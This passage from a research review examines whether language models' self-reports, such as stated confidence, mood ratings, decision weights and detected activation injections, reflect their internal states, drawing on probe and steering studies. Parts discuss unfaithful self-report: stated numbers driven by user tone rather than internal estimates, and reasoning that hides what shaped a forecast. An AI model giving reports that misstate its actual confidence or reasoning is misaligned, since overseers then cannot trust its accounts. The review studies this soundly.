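The ratio is the share of the initial uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence rating removes. In the invented example with 300 answers, the ratio is 9% for the internal estimates and for the stated numbers 80, 90 and 95, but zero when the model always states 95. For token probabilities on trivia questions, Cacioli found ratios between 15% and 30% in four models.

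### Comparing 33 models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest comparison of stated confidence. It covers 33 models, each answering up to 1,500 MMLU questions and stating its confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.765, close to the 0.79 that Dai and Wang reported, so the mistake in their figures for this model may be in the accuracies rather than the AUROC.

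On average, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and worst in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). The pattern was reliable across the models as a group but not within individual models, partly because strong models made few mistakes in each subject.

A higher AUROC does not always mean that a model has become better at judging its answers. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, compared with 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B. Cacioli found that Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only about 3 points lower than Gemma 3's. Most of the gain came from making fewer confident mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, was about 8 points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the confident mistakes they shared.

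The comparison also shows how easily data processing can create a false pattern. The first version reported that GPT-oss-120B had unusually variable confidence and an AUROC of 0.530. But the software had found no confidence rating for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 for each. Without those answers, the AUROC was 0.800, although the remaining answers were not a random sample.

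Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their ranking on that test did not correlate with their ranking by stated confidence. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its numerical ratings had an AUROC of 0.769. These results show that a model's performance with one kind of report is a poor guide to its performance with another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the response format, because the questions differed too.

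### Numbers and words

Asking for words such as "likely" might avoid the preference for round numbers, but a model still has to map an internal magnitude to a word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested whether 19 models use such words consistently. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase meant. For example, a model might turn 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, an error of 7.

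Part of the error is unavoidable, because a model that returns only a few numbers can't reproduce all the others. If it returns $k$ evenly spaced numbers and always picks the nearest, the average error is:

$$\frac{100}{4k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, which limits its error to at least 1.7 points, and its actual error was 4.5. Llama 3 8B returned 12, for a minimum of 2.1, but its error was 27.7, worse than the 25 it would have scored by always answering 50. Llama's error came mainly from using its numbers inconsistently rather than from having too few of them.

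The models ranked eleven common expressions in the same order as people do, but did not always give them the same values. On average, they interpreted "possible" as 51%, while people in earlier studies gave it about 37%. The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher values than people did.

These results concern what the words mean to a model and don't test whether it chooses them well. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 include such phrases in their answers, then converted the phrases to numbers with a table of 115 expressions based on people's judgements. The resulting confidence predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K. The phrases carry information about correctness, but without numerical ratings of the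 same answers, this doesn't show that they carry more than numbers would.

Cacioli tested the seven small models with ten verbal labels as well as with numbers. The prompt for the labels asked about "the answer above" before the models had answered, and five of the models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so this test provides little evidence about verbal scales in general.

When a model states its confidence in words, the reader also has to do a second conversion, from the word back to a probability. If the model uses "possible" for a well-calibrated estimate of 51% and the reader takes it to mean 37%, the reader's estimate is 14 points too low.

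## Testing whether a rating describes the state before the question

A model's rating of how happy or interested it is, unlike its stated confidence, has no right answer to check it against. Asking for the rating may also change the state being rated. Martorell and Bianchi cite psychological research in which asking people to report an emotion changed their physiological response to it.

### What a valid rating needs

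A valid rating of an internal state has to meet four conditions:

- **Tracking:** it rises and falls with the state.
- **Causal dependence:** changing the state changes the rating.
- **Specificity:** it concerns that state and not another, so a happiness rating should not follow how focused the model is.
- **Timing:** it describes the state before the question, which is usually what the person asking wants to know.

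A rating can fail on timing alone, as in this invented example.

| Conversation | State before the question | State after the question | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The rating always equals the state after the question, but its correlation with the state before the question is zero.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for introspection that partly overlap with these conditions. Two of them, accuracy and grounding, together cover tracking, causal dependence and specificity. Accuracy requires the model's description of its state to be correct, and grounding requires the description to depend causally on the aspect of the state it describes.

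Lindsey's third criterion, internality, requires that the state's influence on the rating does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that has just written ten cheerful replies could read them and conclude that it is happy, but anyone with the transcript could conclude the same, so the rating would add no information.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register that it is in a state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the most probable word. Lindsey did not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly. A numeric rating could be useful without it, just as a thermometer is useful without representing that it is measuring temperature.

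Lindsey's criteria do not mention timing, but one of the experiments is relevant to it. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about the word in the next turn, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a direction for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on activations from before the question. A rating that describes an earlier state should pass a similar test.

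### Ratings of four states in conversation

Martorell and Bianchi tested ratings of wellbeing (from sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). Eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, added a question to the copy, and had the model answer with a digit from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so no rating could influence a later one.

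To build the probes, they had each model answer ordinary questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be deeply sad or deeply happy, and compared the average activations. They then read the probes at several points in the conversations. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rose when the probe reading was one standard deviation higher, averaged over the eight models after removing trends over the ten turns. The last column shows the share of the variation in ratings within a conversation that the probe reading explained, averaged over all 32 combinations of model and state.

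| Where researchers read the probe | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the model's last reply | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0% |
| After the rating question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 8.4% |
| Before the next reply, with no rating question | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The ratings followed the probe's readings much more closely when those readings were taken after the question than before it. In combinations with a significant positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. The earlier reading was an average over a whole reply and the later one came from a single token, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a single-token reading from just before the reply did about as badly as the average.

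During a conversation, ratings and probe readings often moved in opposite directions. From the first turn to the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points, while the probe reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings and probe readings for interest and focus also moved in opposite directions.

#### What the question did to the probe

To measure the effect of asking, Martorell and Bianchi compared readings after the question with readings at the start of the next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating:

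$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{question}} - \bar{s}_{\text{no question}}}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{no question}})}$$

The median size of this displacement was 3.1 standard deviations. Questions about length or formality, which concern no internal state, had nearly the same effect. On average, every question moved the readings towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive.

The rating question disturbed the order of the readings as well as shifting them by a large amount. Without the question, readings at the start of consecutive replies had average correlations of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. Readings taken after the question had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.17 with those at the start of the next reply. A large shift alone would not matter for tracking if it were the same for every reading, because their order would not change.

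This loss can account for much of the weak link with the ratings. If the state without the question affects the rating only through the state after it, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

$$r(\text{no question},\ \text{rating}) = r(\text{no question},\ \text{question}) \times r(\text{question},\ \text{rating})$$

For wellbeing, this gives roughly 0.17 × 0.33, or 0.06, and the measured link was 0.04.

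One possible explanation is that the models correctly rated their state when asked, while the earlier reading measured their state before the question. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how they had felt while writing their last reply. This strengthened the link with the earlier reading by only 0.03 to 0.05 for interest, focus and impulsivity, and did not significantly strengthen it for wellbeing.

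#### Steering and specificity

Steering gave more favourable results at first. When the researchers added a probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases. Ratings under negative and positive steering differed by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other states.

But in Llama 3.2 3B, the effect came mostly from steering during the question and the answer. When the researchers steered only before the question, the probe reading for the last reply moved by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, yet the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity barely changed. The focus rating moved by 0.81 points, or 29% of the full effect. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. This is strong evidence that most of this model's ratings did not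 depend on the earlier state, as measured by the probes. The model might still have used information about that state in other directions or layers.

For three of the four states, steering Llama 3.2 3B along the probe's direction moved the rating more than steering along any of 20 random directions. In the 1-billion-parameter version, this held only for wellbeing, and some random directions moved ratings by almost 4 points. Some steering effects may therefore come from general disruption.

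The ratings did worst on specificity. A rating was most closely linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases. Pairing ratings with the four probes at random would give about 8 matches.

The first version of the paper, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, reached a much more positive conclusion. It used 40 conversations per model and reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and earlier probe readings in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation for interest was 0.96. In the revision, the association for that model's interest ratings was 0.88 with probe readings taken after the question, but only 0.11 with readings taken before it. The two versions used different conversations and statistical methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both found that steering usually moved the ratings as expected, so a steering effect alone is weak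 evidence about whether a rating describes the state before or after the question.

### What the probes may have measured

The probes may read the emotion a model expresses rather than a state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi built the probes from replies the model wrote in a sad or happy tone, and checked them partly by asking another model which of two steered replies sounded happier. This check shows that the probes' directions affect tone, but a model could write in a gloomy tone without having any separate state that a wellbeing rating should report.

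This objection could also explain why questions about length moved the probes. The instructions for the "bored" side of the interest probe told the model to keep its replies minimal, and every rating question asked for a single digit. The interest probe moved furthest, by an average of 5.3 standard deviations towards bored. It may have detected that the model was about to give a very short answer. If so, the question changed the planned reply but not necessarily the model's interest.

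The reading after the question may also partly detect the number the model is about to write, because the model computes the digit from the activations at that same token. A probe trained on stated confidence can do the same. The reading after the length question, when the model was not about to give a wellbeing rating, had a link of only 0.07 with the wellbeing rating. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that a rating follows the state that its own question produces, but the same result would appear if the probe were detecting the chosen digit.

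These objections make it less certain that the ratings describe any state, even the one after the question, and they give no added reason to think the ratings describe the state before it.

A noisy probe could hide a real link, but noise is unlikely to be the main explanation. Readings at the start of consecutive replies correlated at about 0.5, so roughly half their variation was stable from one reply to the next. A rating that reported this stable part exactly would correlate with a single reading at about:

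$$\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$$

When the researchers compared different conversations at the same turn, the actual correlation was 0.22 at the first turn and 0.12 in the last four. The probe therefore picked up a fairly stable signal that the ratings mostly did not reflect, although it might be the tone of the conversation.

The results may not hold for the strongest models. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, the researchers stored all the models in a compressed 4-bit form, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. A larger model that could review the conversation might give better ratings, but ratings based on rereading the text would not meet Lindsey's internality criterion.

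Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are much larger models, compares the models' ratings of their own sentiment with readings from emotion probes. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic took the readings after the question, and the correlations were at most moderate. Readings taken then are the most likely to match the ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models' state before the question. Similarly, nobody has shown that Claude Mythos 5.1's sentiment ratings describe its state outside the interviews in which it gave them.

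### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Models can do much better when they report a lasting tendency. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. One character chose between flats, for example, and another between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

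$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, and $\omega_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples contained only choices, not the weights.

The researchers then gave each model 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked it to state how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices in these conversations, so they could not infer the weights from them.

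| Correlation between stated and measured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' stated weights barely correlated with those the trained models used, so common sense about what people want cannot explain the later results. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. In GPT-4o, the measured weights then explained 55% of the variation in the stated weights, up from 29%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

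The improvement also extended to preferences the researchers had not trained. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. A model may draw on the same common-sense assumptions about a character when it chooses and when it states the weights, which may have helped here. But those assumptions don't explain why training on other characters' weights improved the reports so much.

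This is good evidence of tracking and specificity, because each report had to match a particular attribute for a particular character. The evidence for causal dependence is weaker, because learning from the choices changed both the later choices and the stated weights but could have changed them separately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to state the right weights without examining how they decide. Researchers could test this by changing a weight inside the model without further training and seeing whether the stated weight changes to match.

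Timing is much less of a problem for these preferences than for moods. The preferences are part of the model's trained parameters, which a question does not change, and the researchers measured them in other conversations. A question could still change how the model applies them, but the high correlations suggest that any effect was limited.

### Reporting activations along a chosen direction

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested reports that refer directly to activations. The researchers gave models sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, averaged the activations across each sentence, and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1, depending on which side of a dividing point this measurement fell. They then showed a model a series of labelled sentences and asked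 it to label a new one.

Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. Among the other directions, it did better with those along which the activations varied more. It remained well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

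The examples show the model what the numbers mean, which solves a problem with mood ratings. But the model can also succeed without monitoring its activations. If the direction separates moral from immoral sentences, the model only has to judge whether the sentence is moral.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this explanation by randomly shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction. The fitted direction was still a definite one in the activations, but it no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For the directions of greatest variation, simple classifiers trained on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

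The results of Li and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that the model has access to anything the text does not reveal, though they don't rule it out. Activations may vary little along a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and Li and colleagues had already found that low-variance directions are harder to report.

A causal test alone does not solve this problem. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used labelled examples to have models report whether their own knowledge or a contradictory statement was dominant internally. It then changed the activations while keeping the text the same, and found a causal link between the internal state and the report. But Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the embeddings of two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels correctly 50% to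 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

The two findings are compatible. Everything a model writes depends on its activations, including an ordinary judgement about whether a sentence is positive. A report gives privileged access to the model's state only if it also contains information an observer could not get from the text.

### Locating a change that the text does not reveal

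Researchers can keep the text fixed and change only the activations, so the text gives no clue about the change. Lindsey did this by adding a concept's direction to the activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. They reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it.

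*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that an injection can raise the probability of "yes" in general, which fully explained the apparent success in its yes-or-no tests. But Llama 3.1 8B identified which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, and which of two injections was stronger, far more often than chance. Both results depended on injecting the change in early layers. Of these tasks, comparing strengths is the most similar to rating a magnitude.

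Singh and colleagues object that a model may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how such a report arises. They gave the model a prompt with ten labelled positions and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to name the position or answer "none", so a general tendency to say "yes" could not help it choose among the ten.

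| Model | Correct position, average over six sets of labels | Range | Correct "none" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 44% to 65% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 27% to 72% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 39% to 84% | 88% |

Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. But random directions of the same size gave below-chance accuracy, so the models were not just responding to any large disturbance.

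The choice of labels had a large effect. Llama found the position 72% of the time when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, but only 27% of the time when they were number words in random order. The injected changes were of the same kind in both cases, so much of the difference probably arose when the model turned the location into a label.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the position the router activity came from. Restoring the gate heads to their normal activity made the model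 answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

A model can therefore have information about an internal change and still report that nothing happened. The experiment also meets the timing condition better than the mood ratings do, because the router heads used activity from an earlier position, just after the injected token. When their attention was redirected to another position, that position became the model's most common answer, although this worked less reliably in Gemma.

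### Why some reports succeed

The successful reports concern quantities that the researchers fixed in advance and could measure separately from the report.

| Report | What determines the correct answer | Help with the response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood rating | Probe built from expressed tone | Question and 0–9 scale only | Weak link with the state before the question |
| Decision weight | Choices in other conversations | Training on correct weights, in the later test | May be stored knowledge about the preference |
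| Activation label | Sentence's position along a direction | Labelled examples | Text alone may be enough |
| Position of a change | Researchers' own injection | List of possible answers | Unnatural and deliberately strong change |

Asking a model about a decision weight does not change the weight, and a change injected by researchers stays in place. A mood, if a model has one, may shift from one reply to the next, and the rating question could itself affect it by becoming part of the conversation. Stated confidence is closer in this respect to the successful tasks of reporting decision weights and injected changes, since Gemma 3 27B stored a confidence signal before the prompt requested a rating.

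The models also had more guidance in the successful tasks. The mood question doesn't define what a 7 means or which part of the model's activity the rating should describe. Training on correct reports greatly improved the stated decision weights, so some of the failure in mood ratings may come from an undefined scale. An undefined scale would not explain why steering before the question had so little effect on most ratings in Llama 3.2 3B.

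One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show a model some of its own replies, each labeled with a probe reading taken before any question and converted to a scale from 0 to 9, then ask it for the number for a new reply. They would compare its answers with those of a classifier that sees only the transcript, and would also need to steer the model's activations before the question while leaving the text unchanged. If the model predicted the readings more accurately than the classifier and its numbers changed with the steering, it could report the earlier state once it knew the scale. If it only matched the classifier and its numbers did not change with the steering, it would be rating the text.

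## Telling miscalibration, mapping distortion and unfaithful report apart

When a model's stated confidence is too high, five steps can narrow down the cause:

1. Compare an internal measure of confidence with outcomes. If answers with an internal reading of 80% are right only 60% of the time, the internal estimate is miscalibrated.
2. Compare the stated number with the internal measure, question by question. If they match, the model may be reporting its estimate, whether or not that estimate is sound.
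3. If they don't match, test whether a single increasing curve turns the internal readings into the stated numbers. A good fit on new questions suggests a mapping distortion.
4. Change the internal magnitude and check whether the stated number changes as the curve predicts. If it doesn't, the match or the curve was only a correlation.
5. Change something that should not matter, such as the user's tone. If the stated number changes while the internal magnitude stays the same, something else affects the report.

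The order of the steps matters because the earlier results are needed to interpret the later ones. The first step tests whether the internal estimate is sound. If it isn't, a stated number that matches it isn't useful to the reader. The fourth step requires a prediction from the third.

### Three models with the same calibration error

Three hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions, in five groups of 200. Each model's internal estimate of its chance of being right is 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the group. Model A's estimates are 20 points too high, and it states them exactly. Model B's estimates are correct, but it states higher numbers. Model C's estimates are also correct, but it states 82% after a curt message and 98% after a friendly one, regardless of its estimate. Half the messages in each group are friendly and half are curt.

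| Internal estimate | A: right | A: stated | B: right | B: stated | C: right | C: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 82% or 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 86% | 60% | 82% or 98% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 82% or 98% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 94% | 80% | 82% or 98% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 98% | 90% | 82% or 98% |

All three models have a calibration error of 0.20. AUROC distinguishes Model C from the other two, because C's stated numbers rank right and wrong answers no better than chance. It hardly distinguishes A (0.66) from B (0.69), because both rank the five groups correctly.

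Recalibrating the stated numbers on outcomes does not separate A from B either. It replaces each number with how often the answers given that number were right. Model A's 50% becomes 30%, Model B's 82% becomes 50%, and both of Model C's numbers become 70%. The calibration error falls to zero for all three models.

Researchers need an internal measure to tell which step went wrong in A and B, because either fault could have produced each model's stated numbers and outcomes. A model with inflated internal estimates of 82% to 98% would match B's data if it stated them exactly. A's data could have come from a model that had sound estimates of 30% to 70% and added 20 points to each.

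| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the internal estimates | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gap between internal estimate and stated number | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Increasing curve from one to the other | Yes, a straight match | Yes | No |
| Stated number when researchers raise an internal estimate from 60% to 80% | 60% to 80% | 86% to 94% | No change |
| Stated number when the tone goes from curt to friendly | No change | No change | 82% to 98% |
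| Diagnosis | Miscalibrated internal estimate | Mapping distortion | Unfaithful report |

The internal measure must have a scale that isn't fitted to outcomes. Training calibrates a correctness probe against outcomes, so the probe would read 30% to 70% in Model A and make Model A look like Model B. Agreement among samples and the probabilities of lettered options have their own scales, although each can mislead in other ways. If these two measures disagree about the first step, the diagnosis depends on which one researchers trust.

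Model B's curve happens to be a straight line. With $m$ for the internal estimate and $R$ for the stated number, both between 0 and 1:

$$R = 0.62 + 0.4\,m, \qquad m = \frac{R - 0.62}{0.4}$$

Anyone who knows this curve can convert a stated 90% back to the internal 70%. This can't be done for Model C, because its stated number contains no information about its internal estimate.

### Noise and mixed causes

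Real measurements are noisier, so even a faithful report will not fit a curve exactly. Researchers can estimate the best possible fit by measuring both quantities twice. If repeated stated numbers correlate at $r_{RR}$ and repeated internal readings at $r_{mm}$, and the noise in the two is unrelated, the highest correlation to expect between them is:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{RR}\; r_{mm}}$$

With values of 0.8 and 0.7, the maximum correlation is about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.60 would be fairly close to that, but one of 0.10 would not.

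A model's stated numbers can also fit its internal estimates well without being based on them. For example, a model might state high confidence whenever a question is short, and short questions might happen to be easy. Its stated numbers would then rise with its internal estimates even if it never used those estimates to choose a number. The fourth step can reveal this because it changes the estimate while keeping the question the same. The change has to target the estimate, so a steering direction built from stated numbers would not work.

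Many models will fall between B and C. A hypothetical Model D has the same five internal estimates. Its stated numbers rise with the estimate from 70% to 86%, but they also move up or down by a fixed amount depending on the user's tone. If that amount is 4 points, tone accounts for a third of the variation in the stated numbers. If it is 8 points, tone accounts for two thirds, and the report is mainly unfaithful. These shares depend on the questions. If the questions were all equally difficult, the estimate would not vary and tone would account for all of the variation, so researchers should report how widely both the estimate and the tone varied.

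Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of tone on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10, with a short text placed before the task. One critical text said the model's last answer was full of mistakes, and one irrelevant text described a conversation with a toaster.

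| Text before the task | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Criticism raised the models' stated confidence, and so did the irrelevant text. Tone could change the internal estimate as well as the report, but sensible updating cannot explain this pattern, since a model that has just made mistakes has a reason to be less sure. Asking the models to make their ratings reflect their token probabilities had no significant effect.

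But these models differed from Model C. The largest shift was 0.38 points, and even with no added text, token probability explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from sources the experiment did not identify, which could include an internal estimate that token probability measures badly.

The same study shows why the second step has to be done question by question. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures within each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48, but the mean correlation across individual questions was 0.135. Among their 30 models, more spread-out ratings tended to correlate better with token probability but differ from it more in value.

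Some stated numbers barely vary. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL 2B answered questions about images of varying quality. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including one in which only 22% of its answers were right. An internal measure from the same predictions detected errors with an AUROC of at least 0.82, while stated confidence was near chance in most conditions. The stated confidence could be an extreme case of rounding, or a default number that the model gives regardless of the internal magnitude. Pushing that magnitude far beyond its usual range could distinguish the two, because only a rounded report should eventually change.

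### Overconfident forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", which would make the forecaster a Model B rather than a Model A. The comparison is unusually clean because they ask the model for the probability that its forecast is right and explain a scoring rule under which stating the true probability earns the best expected score.

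The argument is weakest at its first step. The researchers trained the probe on outcomes, so it would have been better calibrated than the stated numbers even for a Model A. On questions from two other news sources, the probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 for one and 0.140 for the other. These were still lower than the errors of the stated probabilities (0.089 and 0.178), but some of the probe's calibration evidently depended on the kind of question it was trained on.

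Recalibration on outcomes would give the stated probabilities the same advantage. Sarfati and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics, though not on forecasts, with a version of Qwen3 8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers better than any alternative. For the forecaster, the probe and the stated probabilities ranked answers equally well, so recalibration might remove most of the probe's advantage.

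Another of their experiments used an internal measure that they did not fit to outcomes. They made the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster skip its reasoning, and computed the probabilities of its eight most likely answers. On the third of the questions where nearly all the probability was on one answer, the model was right only 54% of the time, or 56% when allowed to reason. If that concentration is a fair measure of internal confidence, the larger forecaster, like Model A, was badly overconfident before it stated any number. The measure somewhat exaggerates confidence, because the researchers rescaled the eight probabilities to add up to 1, ignoring every other possible answer.

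The evidence on the middle steps comes from tests that Sarfati and colleagues designed for a different purpose, to find out whether the forecaster's written reasoning reveals what influences its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. They also planted a misleading article in the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster adopted and cited the false evidence in 81% of them, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

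Some of the 107 silent changes may be noise, because each stated probability was an average of only three samples. If single forecasts typically varied by 10 points, two such averages would differ by about 8 points even with no article removed. In any case, these results concern whether the reasoning is faithful. The stated number can be faithful even when the reasoning is not, because a forecast can respond properly to an article that the reasoning never mentions.

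Across all 1,792 changes to the prompt, larger shifts in the probe's reading went with larger shifts in the stated probability (rank correlation 0.57), and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 silent cases, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. This is evidence against Model C, whose stated number would not have depended on the articles, but it fits Models A and B equally well. It also does not complete the fourth step, because removing an article could change the internal estimate and the stated number separately.

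Forecasts were largely fixed before the reasoning began. In the 32-billion-parameter version, confidence stated without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with confidence stated after reasoning, and the answer was the same for 67% of the test questions. Reasoning therefore does not create most of the overconfidence. But either an inflated estimate or an inflating response mapping could already be in place by the end of the prompt, so this result does not separate A from B either.

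The data make a wholly unfaithful report unlikely, but they don't show how much of the error lies in the estimate and how much in the mapping. They therefore don't support the claim that the forecaster's self-knowledge is sound and only its report is faulty. That claim is more plausible for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher than that of the stated probabilities (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15) after the researchers excluded cases in which the reasoning already mentioned a probability. The model's activations therefore held information that the stated number lacked, though not necessarily a finished estimate.

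### Corrupted working that stated confidence misses

*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, from August 2026, reports a larger disagreement. It uses 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps each. In 900 of the 1,400 test cases, the researchers replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and carried the error through the later steps. In five Qwen and Llama configurations with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe separated corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC of at least 0.98. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always gave one of the two extreme values, and the paper reports that answers with high and low ratings were wrong about equally often.

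The probe detects whether an earlier step is corrupted, whereas the rating is about the final answer. Among corrupted problems, the probe could not distinguish those in which the corruption had led to a wrong final answer from the rest (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). It therefore fails the first step as a measure of confidence in the final answer, and its disagreement with the stated number is not evidence of a faulty report.

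The models' low accuracy helps explain this. They answered only 13% to 31% of the clean problems correctly, so most final answers would have been wrong even without corruption. A model that accurately reported its chance of being right would give low ratings to most problems, clean or corrupted.

The probe's success may come partly from detecting which tokens are present, such as unusually large numbers. When the researchers averaged activations over the whole prompt, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. At that point, the probe can only use which tokens are present. This can't explain all of the probe's success, because probes at deeper layers still scored at least 0.91 on types of error absent from their training, including answers that were off by 1.

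The study therefore gives some evidence that stated confidence was uninformative, though it does not report the error rates at the two ratings. It does not show that the ratings were unfaithful, because it measured no internal estimate of whether the final answer was correct. Asking the models whether any earlier step contains a mistake would test more directly whether they could report what the probe detects. If they answered no when the probe detected a mistake, and changing the probed signal did not alter the reply, the gap in the paper's title would be real. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* claims only that the signal can be decoded, not that it affects what the models write.

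### Does a stable distortion count as unfaithful?

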